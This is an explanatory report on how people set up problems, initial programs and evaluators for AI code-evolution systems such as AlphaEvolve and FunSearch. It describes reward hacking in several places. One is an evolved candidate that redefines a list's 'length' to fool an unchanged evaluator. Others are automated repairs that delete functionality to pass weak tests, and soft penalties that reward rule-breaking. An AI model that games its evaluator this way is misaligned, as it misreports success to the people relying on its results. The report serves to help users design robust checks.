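# Human work in defining objectives and evaluators for AI discovery systems

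## What people supply before an automated search begins

AI discovery systems search for new algorithms and mathematical constructions by generating thousands of candidate solutions and keeping those that score well on an automatic test. A language model writes each candidate as a computer program, the test runs and scores it, and the system then prompts the model to improve the better programs. Mathematicians have used these systems to construct combinatorial objects larger than any previously known, and companies now use them to speed up code that their engineers had already tuned by hand.

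People usually supply the test. They also choose the problem, write a first program for the system to improve, and decide which inputs to test on. InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) quotes a practitioner who had studied the published systems and felt that language models get the attention, although nearly all the reported outcomes depend on very well designed search environments. This is one unnamed person's impression, but the mechanics of the search make it plausible.

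### The search loop

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, write the whole procedure down in six lines of pseudocode. In words, one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The system draws a parent program from a database of earlier programs, plus a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's description of the problem.
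3. The language model replies with an edit: a passage of the parent's code to find, and new code to put in its place.
4. The system applies the edit. The result is a new *candidate*, and the *evaluator* (the code, sometimes with a second model acting as judge, that runs a candidate and returns its score) executes it.
5. The candidate enters the database with its score. High scorers have a better chance of becoming parents in later turns.

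A *search run* is one execution of this loop from start to finish. This report uses "evaluator" for what many papers call a "verifier" or "fitness function."

*Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. The traditional method starts from a random graph and adds or removes single edges as long as the score improves. The newer systems instead change a program that generates the graph, and score the program by the graph it produces. A language-model call takes far more computation than flipping an edge, but short programs can often generate good graphs, so the search may need thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

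No person scores candidates while the search runs. According to Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target*, AlphaEvolve can search on a problem only if every candidate can be scored automatically, without anyone judging the quality of solutions by hand. Anything a mathematician or engineer would have noticed by looking at a candidate affects which programs survive only if it was built into the evaluator beforehand.

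### FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the open versions

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the first of the two Google DeepMind systems. FunSearch evolved a single short Python function and used about a million samples from a language model. Its best-known result is a cap set (a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, no three of which sum to zero modulo 3) with 512 members in eight dimensions, the largest found up to then. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. It rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language, needs only thousands of samples, and can use evaluators that run for hours. Its results include a way to multiply two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 scalar multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. Google opened it to all its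 cloud customers on July 9, 2026. Developers outside Google have built open-source systems on the same plan, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve, DeepEvolve and CodeEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its system matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

### The three artifacts

Users can now download or rent the search machinery, but they must still supply the *specification*, meaning everything people fix before a run. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the language models, the program database and the component that builds prompts. The customer must design and implement the evaluator, because a suitable one depends too heavily on the customer's own field. OpenEvolve divides the work in much the same way. The example command in its *Open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve*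 takes an initial program, an evaluator file and a configuration file.

Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) built a user interface for AlphaEvolve and studied 11 mathematicians using it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, they list three artifacts that a user has to provide: a problem statement, an initial program and an evaluation function. Google's sales material, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), lists only the program and the evaluator as core inputs, but the programming interface also requires a problem description.

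**The problem statement** describes the goal in ordinary language. The system copies it into the prompts, so it affects what the model proposes. Georgiev and colleagues found that including expert advice there almost always led to significantly better results. The problem statement has no effect on the score, however. If it says that a construction must work for graphs of every size, but the evaluator tests only graphs with 50 vertices, a program that works for 50 vertices and crashes on 51 still gets full marks.

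**The initial program** gives the model something to edit. The user marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and the rest stays as a fixed skeleton. The marked code can be as simple as one-line functions that return a constant. The skeleton often takes more thought to write. For cap sets, the FunSearch team wrote a greedy procedure that adds one vector at a time and skips any vector that would break the cap-set condition. FunSearch evolved only the function that ranks the vectors. A bad ranking therefore produced a small cap set but not an invalid one, unless the evolved function tampered with the surrounding code. When a system evolves the entire construction procedure, it loses this protection, so the evaluator has to catch invalid objects.

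**The evaluation function** takes a candidate and returns one or more numbers, which the system tries to maximize. In mathematics it can be very short. For a problem like the 50-vertex graph, Novikov and colleagues describe a function that runs the evolved code to get a graph, checks that the graph has the required property, and returns its size. In industrial uses it may have to compile code, run it on particular hardware and time it.

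AlphaEvolve cannot modify this third artifact, the evaluator, as Bäuerle and colleagues note. In the cloud version the separation is also physical, since the evaluator runs on the customer's own machines and Google's service receives only the scores. However, this protects only the text of the evaluator. The evaluator still has to execute the candidate's code, and code that runs in the same process can change what the evaluator's own operations return. One of the mathematicians reported a candidate that defined a new type of list with its own meaning of "length", so the evaluator got a false length even though its code was unchanged. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* accordingly advises users to put the scoring logic in a separate file that the language model cannot see. In the example that Novikov and colleagues printed a year earlier, the evaluation function is in the same file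 as the code being evolved.

### Loopholes

A *loophole* is a way to score well under the evaluator without solving the intended problem. Researchers call using a loophole an exploit, or *reward hacking*, and Bäuerle and colleagues describe it as a frequent failure pattern in AlphaEvolve experiments. The word "loophole" covers two different faults, which people find by different means.

The evaluator may compute its score incorrectly. In the 50-vertex graph example, suppose the loop that checks for four-cycles stops one vertex too early. A candidate can then include forbidden cycles through the last vertex and score higher for the extra edges. That score is wrong by the author's own definition, so ordinary testing can expose the error. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* tells users to run the evaluator on deliberately broken functions before the search starts, and they could also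 run it on graphs with known answers.

An evaluator can also compute exactly what its author wrote down when the author wanted something else. Mathematicians already know the best possible graph for 50 vertices, the Hoffman–Singleton graph with 175 edges. A candidate that lists those edges from memory gets the top score, as it should. But if the user was hoping for a general pattern that extends to larger graphs, the run has failed. Testing the evaluator against known answers will not reveal this, because every answer it gives is right. Someone has to look at the winning program and notice that it is useless. InfoQ gives the commercial equivalent of code that really is fast and passes its tests, but is subtly wrong in ways the tests do not catch.

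Both faults are older than language models. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues collected anecdotes from researchers who had evolved programs and simulated creatures by random mutation and selection. In one, virtual animals selected for speed grew tall and then fell over, which counted as fast movement. In another, GenProg, a tool that repairs software by mutating it, had to fix a faulty sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list. Researchers remembered these stories because they were funny, so they don't show how often such things happen. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long, Achour and Rinard, 2015) provides something closer to a rate. It re-examined the repairs that GenProg and two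 similar tools had reported as successes. Most of the repaired programs gave incorrect outputs on the tests they were reported to have passed, because of errors in the code that ran the tests. The overwhelming majority of the repairs were incorrect and amounted to deleting functionality, which the weak test suites failed to catch. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that could only delete functionality, and it produced at least as many test-passing repairs as each of its predecessors.

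### Why small errors matter under search

An evaluator that errs once in a thousand cases would be good for checking a single program. It is less suitable for a search run, which applies it thousands of times and then uses only the top-ranked results.

Suppose a run produces 10,000 candidates, only one of which is a genuine improvement, and the evaluator has a *false-acceptance rate* of 0.1%, meaning it gives a high score to one in a thousand candidates that do not solve the problem. The expected number of false successes is 9,999 × 0.001, or about ten. The user then sees about eleven apparent discoveries, and picking one at random gives about a 9% chance of getting the real one. In general, with N candidates, g genuine improvements (all of which the evaluator recognizes) and a false-acceptance rate f, the genuine share of the apparent successes is roughly g / (g + (N − g)f). When genuine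 improvements are rare, most apparent successes are real only if f is less than about g/N, which is one in 10,000 in this example.

Actual runs vary widely in size. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius report that Klarna, a payments company, went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. Google Cloud caps a run at 100,000 programs. FunSearch's results took about a million samples. The error rates below are illustrative.

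| Run | Candidates | False successes at 0.1% | False successes at 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Klarna | 6,000 | 6 | 0.06 |
| Example above | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Google Cloud's limit | 100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| FunSearch | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

These figures probably understate the problem because they treat each candidate as an independent draw. In the loop, high scorers become parents. If the system chose its next parents evenly from the eleven apparent successes, ten out of eleven children would descend from a false one. Suppose half of those children inherit the loophole. That fraction is invented, but a small edit to a program often leaves most of its behaviour intact. The next 1,000 candidates would then contain about 450 false successes, compared with one at the original error rate.

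These systems can favor candidates that exploit loopholes in the evaluator, for two reasons. First, FunSearch keeps several separate populations, periodically empties the worse half of them, and restarts each with a copy of one of the best programs from the survivors. This spreads loopholes as well as it spreads good ideas. Second, no valid graph in the 50-vertex problem has more than 175 edges, but a candidate that exploits the edge counter can report any number, so false successes will tend to rank above the real one.

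Wrongly rejecting an improvement does much less damage than wrongly accepting a bad candidate. If the evaluator rejects one improvement in a thousand, the run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing its discovery, and selection does not multiply the error.

Eleven candidates are few enough to check by hand, and in mathematics a second, independent test of a finished construction often takes little effort. This is a good reason to believe published constructions that other people have verified. But checking at the end does not recover the computation used on descendants of false parents, and the one genuine improvement may have had few descendants. One of the mathematicians told Bäuerle and colleagues that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." Participants frequently ended up launching an exploratory run, watching where it went, and restarting with a modified specification.

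## Turning a research question into a problem a machine can search

Before anyone can write a scoring function, someone has to decide what a candidate represents, which part of the program may change, and what advice goes into the prompt. These choices determine which answers a search run can reach, and the score only ranks those answers. Most of the public evidence on how much these choices matter comes from two papers. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared elaborate search systems with very simple ones.

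### What a candidate represents

Many open problems ask for the best constant in an inequality that holds for every function, or every set, of some type. A search cannot check every function, but it can find an example, which bounds the constant from one side only. For example, the kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11 dimensions, a valid arrangement of 593 spheres proves that the number is at least 593. Proving that it is at most 868 requires an argument about all possible arrangements, and Georgiev and colleagues had no way to use AlphaEvolve for that half of the problem.

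The user also has to describe each example with finitely many numbers. For several problems about functions, the team allowed only step functions, so each candidate was a list of heights. Restrictions like this can exclude the best answer. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, floating-point arithmetic cannot decide whether a point lies exactly on a line. The team therefore gave the points whole-number coordinates and the lines rational slopes and intercepts. That made the test exact, but some arrangements cannot be drawn this way, so the search could no longer find them.

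The team's first problem went badly, and they blame their own inexperience. They wanted a function that overlaps heavily with every copy of itself shifted by a distance between 0 and 1. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and it always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the numerical integration and got impossibly high scores. They also wrote part of the search themselves, in an evaluator that tried thousands of simple transformations of each proposed function. AlphaEvolve could not change those transformations, and the team concluded that this had held it back. If they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with fixed step sizes, and let AlphaEvolve write the search procedure.

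### Constructions, search programs and general programs

The simplest approach is to evolve a program that builds the object directly, as in the 50-vertex graph example, but each expensive call to the language model then yields only one object.

The team addressed this with *search mode*, which became their standard setting. Each candidate is itself a search program. The evaluator gives it a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects with little compute. The evaluator also gives each new program the best construction found so far and scores the program on how much it improves that construction. Broad exploratory programs tend to do well early in a run and specialized ones later. A chain of programs often produces the final record, so the last program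 may be useless without the others.

In *generalizer mode*, a candidate is a program that must solve the problem for any size n, and the evaluator scores it across a range of sizes. The team hoped that AlphaEvolve would find a pattern in its own solutions for small n and turn it into a rule. They found that it generalized better when they showed it previous best solutions only for small n than when they gave it more data.

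| What evolves | What the evaluator scores | What the user gets | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A direct construction | The one object the program builds | An object, often with a readable recipe | One model call per object |
| A search program (search mode) | The best object found within the time limit | An object for one size | The program rarely explains the object |
| A general program (generalizer mode) | Average performance over many sizes | A rule that may hold for every size | Much harder to find |

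The team tried both modes on a version of the Kakeya needle problem. The task is to slide n thin triangles, each pointing in a slightly different direction, so that together they cover as little area as possible. In search mode, with no hints, AlphaEvolve beat a known construction by Keich within five to ten evolution steps, or about one to two hours. The arrangements looked irregular, and nobody could infer a rule from them for other values of n.

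Generalizer mode needed more help. The team intervened at least three times before it produced its final general program. AlphaEvolve's first general programs fell short of Keich's construction, especially for large n. The team added hints to avoid the approach it kept using, but the next programs also fell short. They then suggested Keich's construction as a starting point, and AlphaEvolve extended it from powers of two to other values of n. Performance jumped around the powers of two, so the team looked at the pictures, saw a triangle placed far from the rest, and prompted AlphaEvolve to pack more densely.

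A general program can be useful even when its construction isn't the best possible. In a three-dimensional problem about Nikodym sets, which the next part defines, AlphaEvolve built its sets from complicated high-degree surfaces that were hard to analyze. The mathematicians replaced these by hand with simpler surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and got a bound that beat both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. A list of coordinates from search mode would have given them less to simplify.

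### What advice in the prompt changes

The cleanest experiment on advice concerns Nikodym sets in the plane. In a finite plane with q² points, where q is a power of a prime, a set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the plane has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. When q is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew of sets of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q), where the last term is an error of at most a constant times q log q.

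Georgiev and colleagues first ran AlphaEvolve without hints, and it found only sets of size q² − O(q log q). They then repeated the experiment, telling it that a set of size q² − q^(3/2) + O(q log q) was possible but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a small constant times q^(3/2) points, and eventually found several that matched the known size. For q = 10,201, which is 101², q^(3/2) is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000, so if we ignore the constants, the hint increased the number of points left out by a factor of about eleven.

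It's unclear why a bare number helped so much, and the team calls the effect curious. The hint was available only because the answer was already known. On an open problem, nobody can truthfully promise that a better bound exists, although an expert may have a good guess.

One grid problem asks for the largest set of points on an n × n grid in which no three points form an isosceles triangle, counting flat triangles. The best sets known for grids of side 16 and 32 had 28 and 56 points, and for many small grids doubling the side doubles the size of the best set. Earlier researchers therefore guessed that 112 points would fit on the 64 × 64 grid, but after many months of attempts they had only 110. Georgiev and colleagues studied those earlier sets and put three guesses in the prompt as advice. The best sets are probably close to having four-fold symmetry, the axes of symmetry may not meet exactly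 at the center, and most points probably lie near the edge. After a few days AlphaEvolve found a set of 112. On the 100 × 100 grid it raised the record from 160 to 164. The team reports no run without the advice, so it is unclear how much the advice contributed.

AlphaEvolve could not beat the record for difference bases without expert advice. A difference basis for n is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. Its quality is the square of its size divided by n, with lower values better. The previous record was a set of 128 numbers covering everything up to 6,166, which gives 128²/6166 ≈ 2.6571. The team showed AlphaEvolve correct code for generating Singer difference sets, a classical family from finite geometry, and it modified this code to reach 2.6390. Mathematicians have proved that the value cannot go below about 2.434, so the new set closed roughly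 8% of the gap between the old record and that bound.

Georgiev and colleagues also write that AlphaEvolve "has always performed much better" when the user is an expert in the problem, and they credit the advice that experts put in the prompt. This is their impression from a great many experiments; they give no counts and describe no controlled test. Experts may also choose better representations and scores, and the claim doesn't separate the effects of those choices from the effect of the advice.

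Advice is not always necessary. Without any human hints, AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound in one problem about sums and differences of sets from 1.0598 to 1.1219. On a closely related problem, also without hints, it reached only about 1.21 within a few hours, below the 1.2715 already known from a high-dimensional simplex. An expert could have described that construction in one line of the prompt.

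Advice can also do harm when it comes from experience with a different system. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. ShinkaEvolve's prompt for this problem contains expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners and trying particular optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in three of three runs with this prompt and in one of three with a minimal prompt, though three runs each are too few to rule out chance. When the researchers gave the expert prompt to their two plain methods, both did worse, with sums falling from 2.632 to 2.626 for one and from 2.6359 to 2.621 for the other. They suspect that the prompt's writers had watched ShinkaEvolve's mistakes and added instructions to prevent those particular mistakes.

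### How much the search method explains

If framing and advice matter this much, a published discovery may be weak evidence of how good the search system behind it is. Gideoni and colleagues tried to measure the search system's contribution using two deliberately simple methods. *Random sampling* asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. *Sequential sampling* asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a few that ran successfully, asks for another batch, and repeats for several generations. Unlike AlphaEvolve, neither method favors high-scoring programs as the basis for new ones.

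They ran random sampling, sequential sampling and ShinkaEvolve on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with the same minimal prompts and a budget of $20 per method for each problem. Random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and sequential sampling did so on six. Results for five of the nine are below, along with AlphaEvolve's published results.

| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
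| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

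All four methods got the same value on the uncertainty inequality, which suggested that they had reached a limit. The inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform. Each has a distance from the origin beyond which it is never negative. The product of the two distances cannot fall below some constant, and any single function gives an upper bound on that constant. AlphaEvolve's version came from a 2017 mathematics paper and built the function from the first four terms of a series, so a candidate consisted of only three free numbers.

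Gideoni and colleagues changed the version of the problem by allowing eight terms and rescaling the polynomials in the series, which had caused numerical instability at higher orders. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods then all reached 0.3482. Searching within the old version had improved the bound by 0.0002, and changing the version improved it by a further 0.0039, roughly twenty times as much. A person had to make this change because the form of the function was part of the fixed specification, which the systems could not alter.

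This is strong evidence about one problem. For three others, the researchers ran the reverse test by making the search space smaller. When they capped the radius of the circles at 0.1, for example, all three methods reached 2.514 instead of about 2.64. Lower results were expected, because a smaller space cannot contain a better optimum than the larger space around it. The agreement between the methods is more informative, since it suggests that they were all close to the best result the restricted problem allowed.

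The rest of the table is better evidence that the search method matters. On the second autocorrelation inequality, ShinkaEvolve beat the old record and neither simple method did. On the last two problems, all three $20 methods finished well short of records that AlphaEvolve had broken. Gideoni and colleagues point out that AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup, so its lead doesn't show that evolution was responsible. Still, most of the ties and near-ties are on problems where a candidate is a short list of numbers, while most of the wide gaps are on problems where it is a large or unbounded object.

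Georgiev and colleagues credit one result to the search itself. The task was to choose as many points as possible from an n × n × n grid so that no five lie on a common sphere or plane. An earlier AI-assisted search was optimized for graphics processors. AlphaEvolve ran on much slower ordinary processors, yet it found one more point for each grid of side 7 to 10. The team thinks it did so by trying thousands of unusual local search methods until one happened to work. But random sampling from a language model would also try thousands of methods, and nobody reports having run it on this problem.

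The length of the search also affects the result. On the second autocorrelation inequality, a quick first experiment with AlphaEvolve gave 0.8962. After other researchers published a better value, the team ran it for longer. AlphaEvolve found that gradient-based methods work well on this problem and eventually reached 0.961. But the final step function had 50,000 steps, and using more steps also enlarges the search space, so part of the gain may come from how the problem was framed.

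The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. Sequential sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for data-science competitions, on six of ten competitions. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten tasks that required heuristics for hard optimization problems. *Simple Baselines* recommends that anyone who announces a discovery disclose the expert knowledge and search setup behind it. Without this information, other researchers can't tell whether a better algorithm or a better question produced the result.

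### Problems solved as written but not as meant

The way a problem is framed can limit how good an answer could be, and it can also make the problem so easy that the answer is worth little. The clearest cases of the second kind come from systems that search for proofs. Their evaluator is usually a proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step of an argument. A proof checker hardly ever accepts an invalid proof, but it can only check a proof of the statement somebody gave it.

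In late November 2025 the company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had proved problem 124 on Thomas Bloom's website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem starts with whole numbers d₁, ..., d_r, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(dᵢ − 1) add up to at least 1. For example, 3, 4 and 7 meet this condition because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of distinct powers of these numbers.

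The problem has two versions, both listed on primereboot, a copy of the problem page. The easier version, which Aristotle proved, allows the zeroth power, so the number 1 is available. The harder version starts from the first power or any later one and requires that the bases have no common factor. Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li conjectured the harder version and proved it for the bases 3, 4 and 7.

The easier version can be proved in a few lines. By a known result called Brown's criterion, every whole number is a sum of distinct entries from a list in ascending order if the list starts at 1 and each entry is at most one more than the sum of all earlier entries. Here the list contains all the powers of all the bases. Let x be any entry, and for each base d, let dᵐ be the first power that is at least x. The smaller powers of d add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over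 all the bases, these sums total at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. So x is at most one more than the sum of the smaller entries, and the criterion applies. If the list starts at 3 instead of 1, the argument fails at the first entry.

Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Terence Tao as explaining that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody had noticed until Aristotle found the proof within hours. In the online discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), Bloom confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this version in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. He suggested, as pure speculation, that Erdős may have simply miswritten the harder problem. He also said that he had put the problem on the site and moved on without ever trying to solve it himself, so its 30 years as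 an open problem were weak evidence of difficulty.

The error here, if it was one, was in the original question. People can also introduce errors when they translate a correct question into Lean. According to the mathematician John Baez, Aristotle found a trivial proof of problem 480 by exploiting a mistake in the formal statement.

A Google DeepMind study gives some idea of how often a valid argument fails to address the intended problem. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a mathematics agent called Aletheia on 700 conjectures that Bloom's site listed as open. A language model screened the answers, and human experts then graded them. According to DAIR.AI's summary of the paper, Aletheia produced 212 candidate solutions. The graders found 63 of them technically correct, but only 13 of those meaningfully addressed the intended problem. A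 checker that tested only whether each argument was valid would have passed all 63, including the roughly four in five that didn't meaningfully address the problem.

The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) splits the 13 into five apparently new solutions and eight cases in which the answer was already in the literature. Google DeepMind (2026) later counted four autonomous solutions. The survey also warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, partly because the "open" label on the 700 comes from the website. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that, in practice, the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and did not find one.

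Catching a misstated problem takes someone who knows the question's purpose. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and that Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, let Aristotle complete the formal proof for problem 367 but wrote the final statement by hand to guard against AI exploits.

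*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems for testing AI systems, rejected Vaught's conjecture for a similar reason. The conjecture concerns how many countable structures can satisfy a given set of axioms. In the version taken from the collection's source, this number cannot be an infinite number strictly between the number of whole numbers and the number of real numbers. Under the continuum hypothesis, an assumption that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute, no such number exists, so the statement is true for reasons unrelated to Vaught's question.

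## Writing the scoring function

Nearly every candidate in a search run fails to solve the problem, so the scoring function mostly ranks failures. A pass/fail test would give almost all of them the same score, and the system would have no basis for choosing which ones to build on. Whoever writes the function has to decide which failures are closer to success, often without knowing what a success would look like.

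AlphaEvolve only maximizes, so Google Cloud's *Scoring approaches* tells users who want low latency to return the latency with a minus sign. The score must also rise consistently as candidates improve. Mathematicians often write a *loss* instead, which the search minimizes and which reaches zero when the problem is solved.

Some questions have no obvious quantity to score. Erdős and Gyárfás asked whether a finite graph in which every vertex has at least three neighbors must contain a cycle whose length is a power of two, such as 4, 8 or 16. To search for a counterexample, Georgiev and colleagues wrote a score that was negative for every graph except a counterexample. It subtracted a penalty if any vertex had fewer than three neighbors, and a weighted count of the cycles whose length was a power of two. A graph with three such cycles could therefore score higher than a graph with thirty. The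 search found no counterexample among graphs of up to 40 vertices.

### Counting contacts or measuring distances

One geometry problem that Georgiev and colleagues worked on is whether seven infinitely long cylinders of radius 1 can all touch each other. Two such cylinders touch exactly when their axes are a distance of 2 apart, so the team minimized the sum of (2 − distance)² over all pairs of axes. This score is continuous, unlike the obvious one, which counts how many cylinders touch and gives minus infinity to any arrangement in which they overlap.

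For a single pair, the two scores compare as follows:

| Distance between axes | Discrete score | Continuous loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | No contact | 0.01 |
| 2.01 | No contact | 0.0001 |
| 2 | One contact | 0 |
| 1.99 | Minus infinity | 0.0001 |

An edit that moves the axes from 2.1 to 2.01 apart is progress, but it doesn't change the discrete score. Almost all random arrangements have no contacts, so a search that uses the count starts with no signal to guide it. The continuous loss falls with every small improvement, and a slight overlap adds only a small penalty. The loss also suits search mode, because an evolved search program can use standard numerical methods that follow the slope of a smooth function.

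The team says the continuous score made the search faster and more successful, but gives no figures for a run scored by the count. With seven cylinders, AlphaEvolve got the loss down to about 10⁻²³ in two hours. Earlier researchers had used about four months of processor time on one solution and one month on another. However, they had also proved that their cylinders touch exactly, and a solution with a tiny loss still needs such a proof.

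A small loss can be the best available value on a problem with no solution. With eight cylinders the loss never fell below 0.003, which means each distance is off by about 0.01 if the error is spread evenly over the 28 pairs. For seven cylinders the corresponding error is around 10⁻¹². Eight cylinders probably can't all touch. After allowing for symmetry, n cylinders have 4n − 6 adjustable numbers and must satisfy n(n − 1)/2 conditions. That gives 22 numbers and 21 conditions for seven cylinders, and 26 numbers and 28 conditions for eight.

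A user can often get a continuous score by fixing the discrete quantity in advance. For kissing numbers, the team told AlphaEvolve to place 593 spheres, put all of them in contact with the central sphere, and added up 2 − d for every pair whose centers were a distance d < 2 apart. This sum measures how much the spheres overlap instead of how many fit, so it gives a useful score for every arrangement.

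### Partial credit and the last one percent

Bäuerle and colleagues' study of mathematicians using AlphaEvolve includes a conversation between a participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team about a search that had stalled. The problem was to slice every edge of a shape, apparently a high-dimensional cube, with as few hyperplanes as possible. A hyperplane is a flat cut through a space, like a line across a square or a plane through an ordinary cube. It is easy to slice every edge of an n-dimensional cube with n cuts, by making one halfway along each direction.

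The team member said that the system could easily reach n, or n − 1 with the mathematician's hint, but then kept trying new ideas with no indication of whether they were bringing it closer to a better solution. The reward was too *sparse*, meaning that the score improved too rarely to guide the search. The mathematician asked for partial scores, so that 5.1 would mean six hyperplanes that were close to being five. The team member suggested treating six hyperplanes as closer to a solution with five if five of them did almost all the work than if each did a sixth of it.

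The mathematician thought it natural to score the share of edges sliced, but warned that in this kind of problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." In response, the team member set a fairly high penalty for missed edges, so that the search could move through incomplete arrangements while still giving priority to complete ones. Bäuerle and colleagues don't say whether this worked.

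A simple example shows why the mathematician was right to worry. Suppose the score is minus the number of hyperplanes, minus w times the share of edges missed. Five hyperplanes that miss 1% of the edges score −5 − 0.01w, and six that miss none score −6. The incomplete arrangement scores higher unless w is at least 100. A ten-dimensional cube has 5,120 edges, so a candidate that could use one fewer hyperplane by missing a single edge would score higher than a complete arrangement for any w below 5,120.

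A large enough weight fixes the ranking, but a near miss may still not lead to a valid solution. Georgiev and colleagues found this with the "happy ending" problem, which asks how many points in the plane guarantee a convex polygon with k corners. They searched for sets of 2^(k−2) + 1 points with no such polygon, using the number of these polygons as the loss. For every k up to 8, AlphaEvolve reduced the loss to one but never to zero. Its best set for k = 8 had 65 points and one convex octagon. Mathematicians had already proved that zero is impossible for k = 4, 5 and 6, so a loss of one was the best possible result in those cases.

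Partial credit can also be too short-sighted. In the Erdős discrepancy problem, the aim was to write the longest sequence of +1s and −1s such that the sum of the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on never goes above 2 or below −2, for any spacing d and any stopping point. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. The team scored each sequence by its length before the first violation, plus a fraction based on how many of the sums ending at the next position broke the limit. The fraction separates sequences that fail at the same place, but it only takes the next position into account, and a sequence that works for 200 terms may have no long continuation. Without guidance, AlphaEvolve reached 200 terms before progress slowed. With a hint about the structure of good sequences, it reached 380 in the same time.

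### When breaking a rule pays

Most problems have rules as well as a goal, so the scoring function must account for candidates that break the rules. A *hard gate* gives every invalid candidate a failing score, whatever its other merits. A *soft penalty* subtracts an amount that grows with the size of the violation.

Georgiev and colleagues used a hard gate for the problem of placing n squares inside a unit square to maximize the sum of their side lengths. A program scored minus infinity if any squares overlapped or stuck out. AlphaEvolve matched the best known arrangements for seven values of n between 10 and 50, but not for some larger ones. The researchers used a soft penalty for a similar problem, packing n copies of a shape into the smallest possible enlarged copy of that shape. The score to minimize was the container's scale plus the total area of overlap. AlphaEvolve set new records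 for 11 and 12 hexagons, and for 11 cubes it reduced the container's side from about 2.912 to 2.895. The two problems are too different for these results to show which method is better.

The danger with a soft penalty is that a candidate may gain more by breaking the rule than it loses. Write the score as

score = value − w × violation,

where w is the penalty weight. Take a valid candidate with value V, and a variant that gains an extra g by committing a violation of size v. The valid candidate scores V and the variant scores V + g − wv, so cheating pays whenever g > wv. To prevent it, w must be at least g/v. For a gain of 0.01, a violation of 0.1 needs a weight of only 0.1, but a violation of one millionth needs a weight of 10,000.

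How large w has to be therefore depends on how the gain shrinks as the violation shrinks:

| Measure of violation | Possible gain | Weight that prevents cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole units, such as missed edges | At most G in total | Anything above G |
| Depth of overlap, δ | At most cδ, for some constant c | Anything above c |
| Area of overlap at a corner, about δ² | About cδ | No fixed weight is enough |

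The last row applies to packing. If the corner of a square pokes straight into a neighbor's side to a depth δ, the area of overlap is δ². Suppose this lets the container shrink by cδ. The overlap then improves the score whenever cδ > wδ², which is true for every depth below c/w. A larger weight w makes these overlaps shallower but never removes them.

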